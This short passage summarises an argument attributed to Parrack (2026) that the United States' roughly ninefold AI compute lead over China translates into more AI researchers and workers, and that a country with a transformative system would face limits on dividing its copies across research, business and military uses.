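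Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that as AI improves, this advantage increasingly means having more AI researchers and more AI workers in the economy and the armed forces. After a cutoff, a country that trained a transformative system would have to divide a fixed number of copies among those uses. The system's owners could plausibly automate AI research within months of training it, while most businesses waited years for enough chips to use it.
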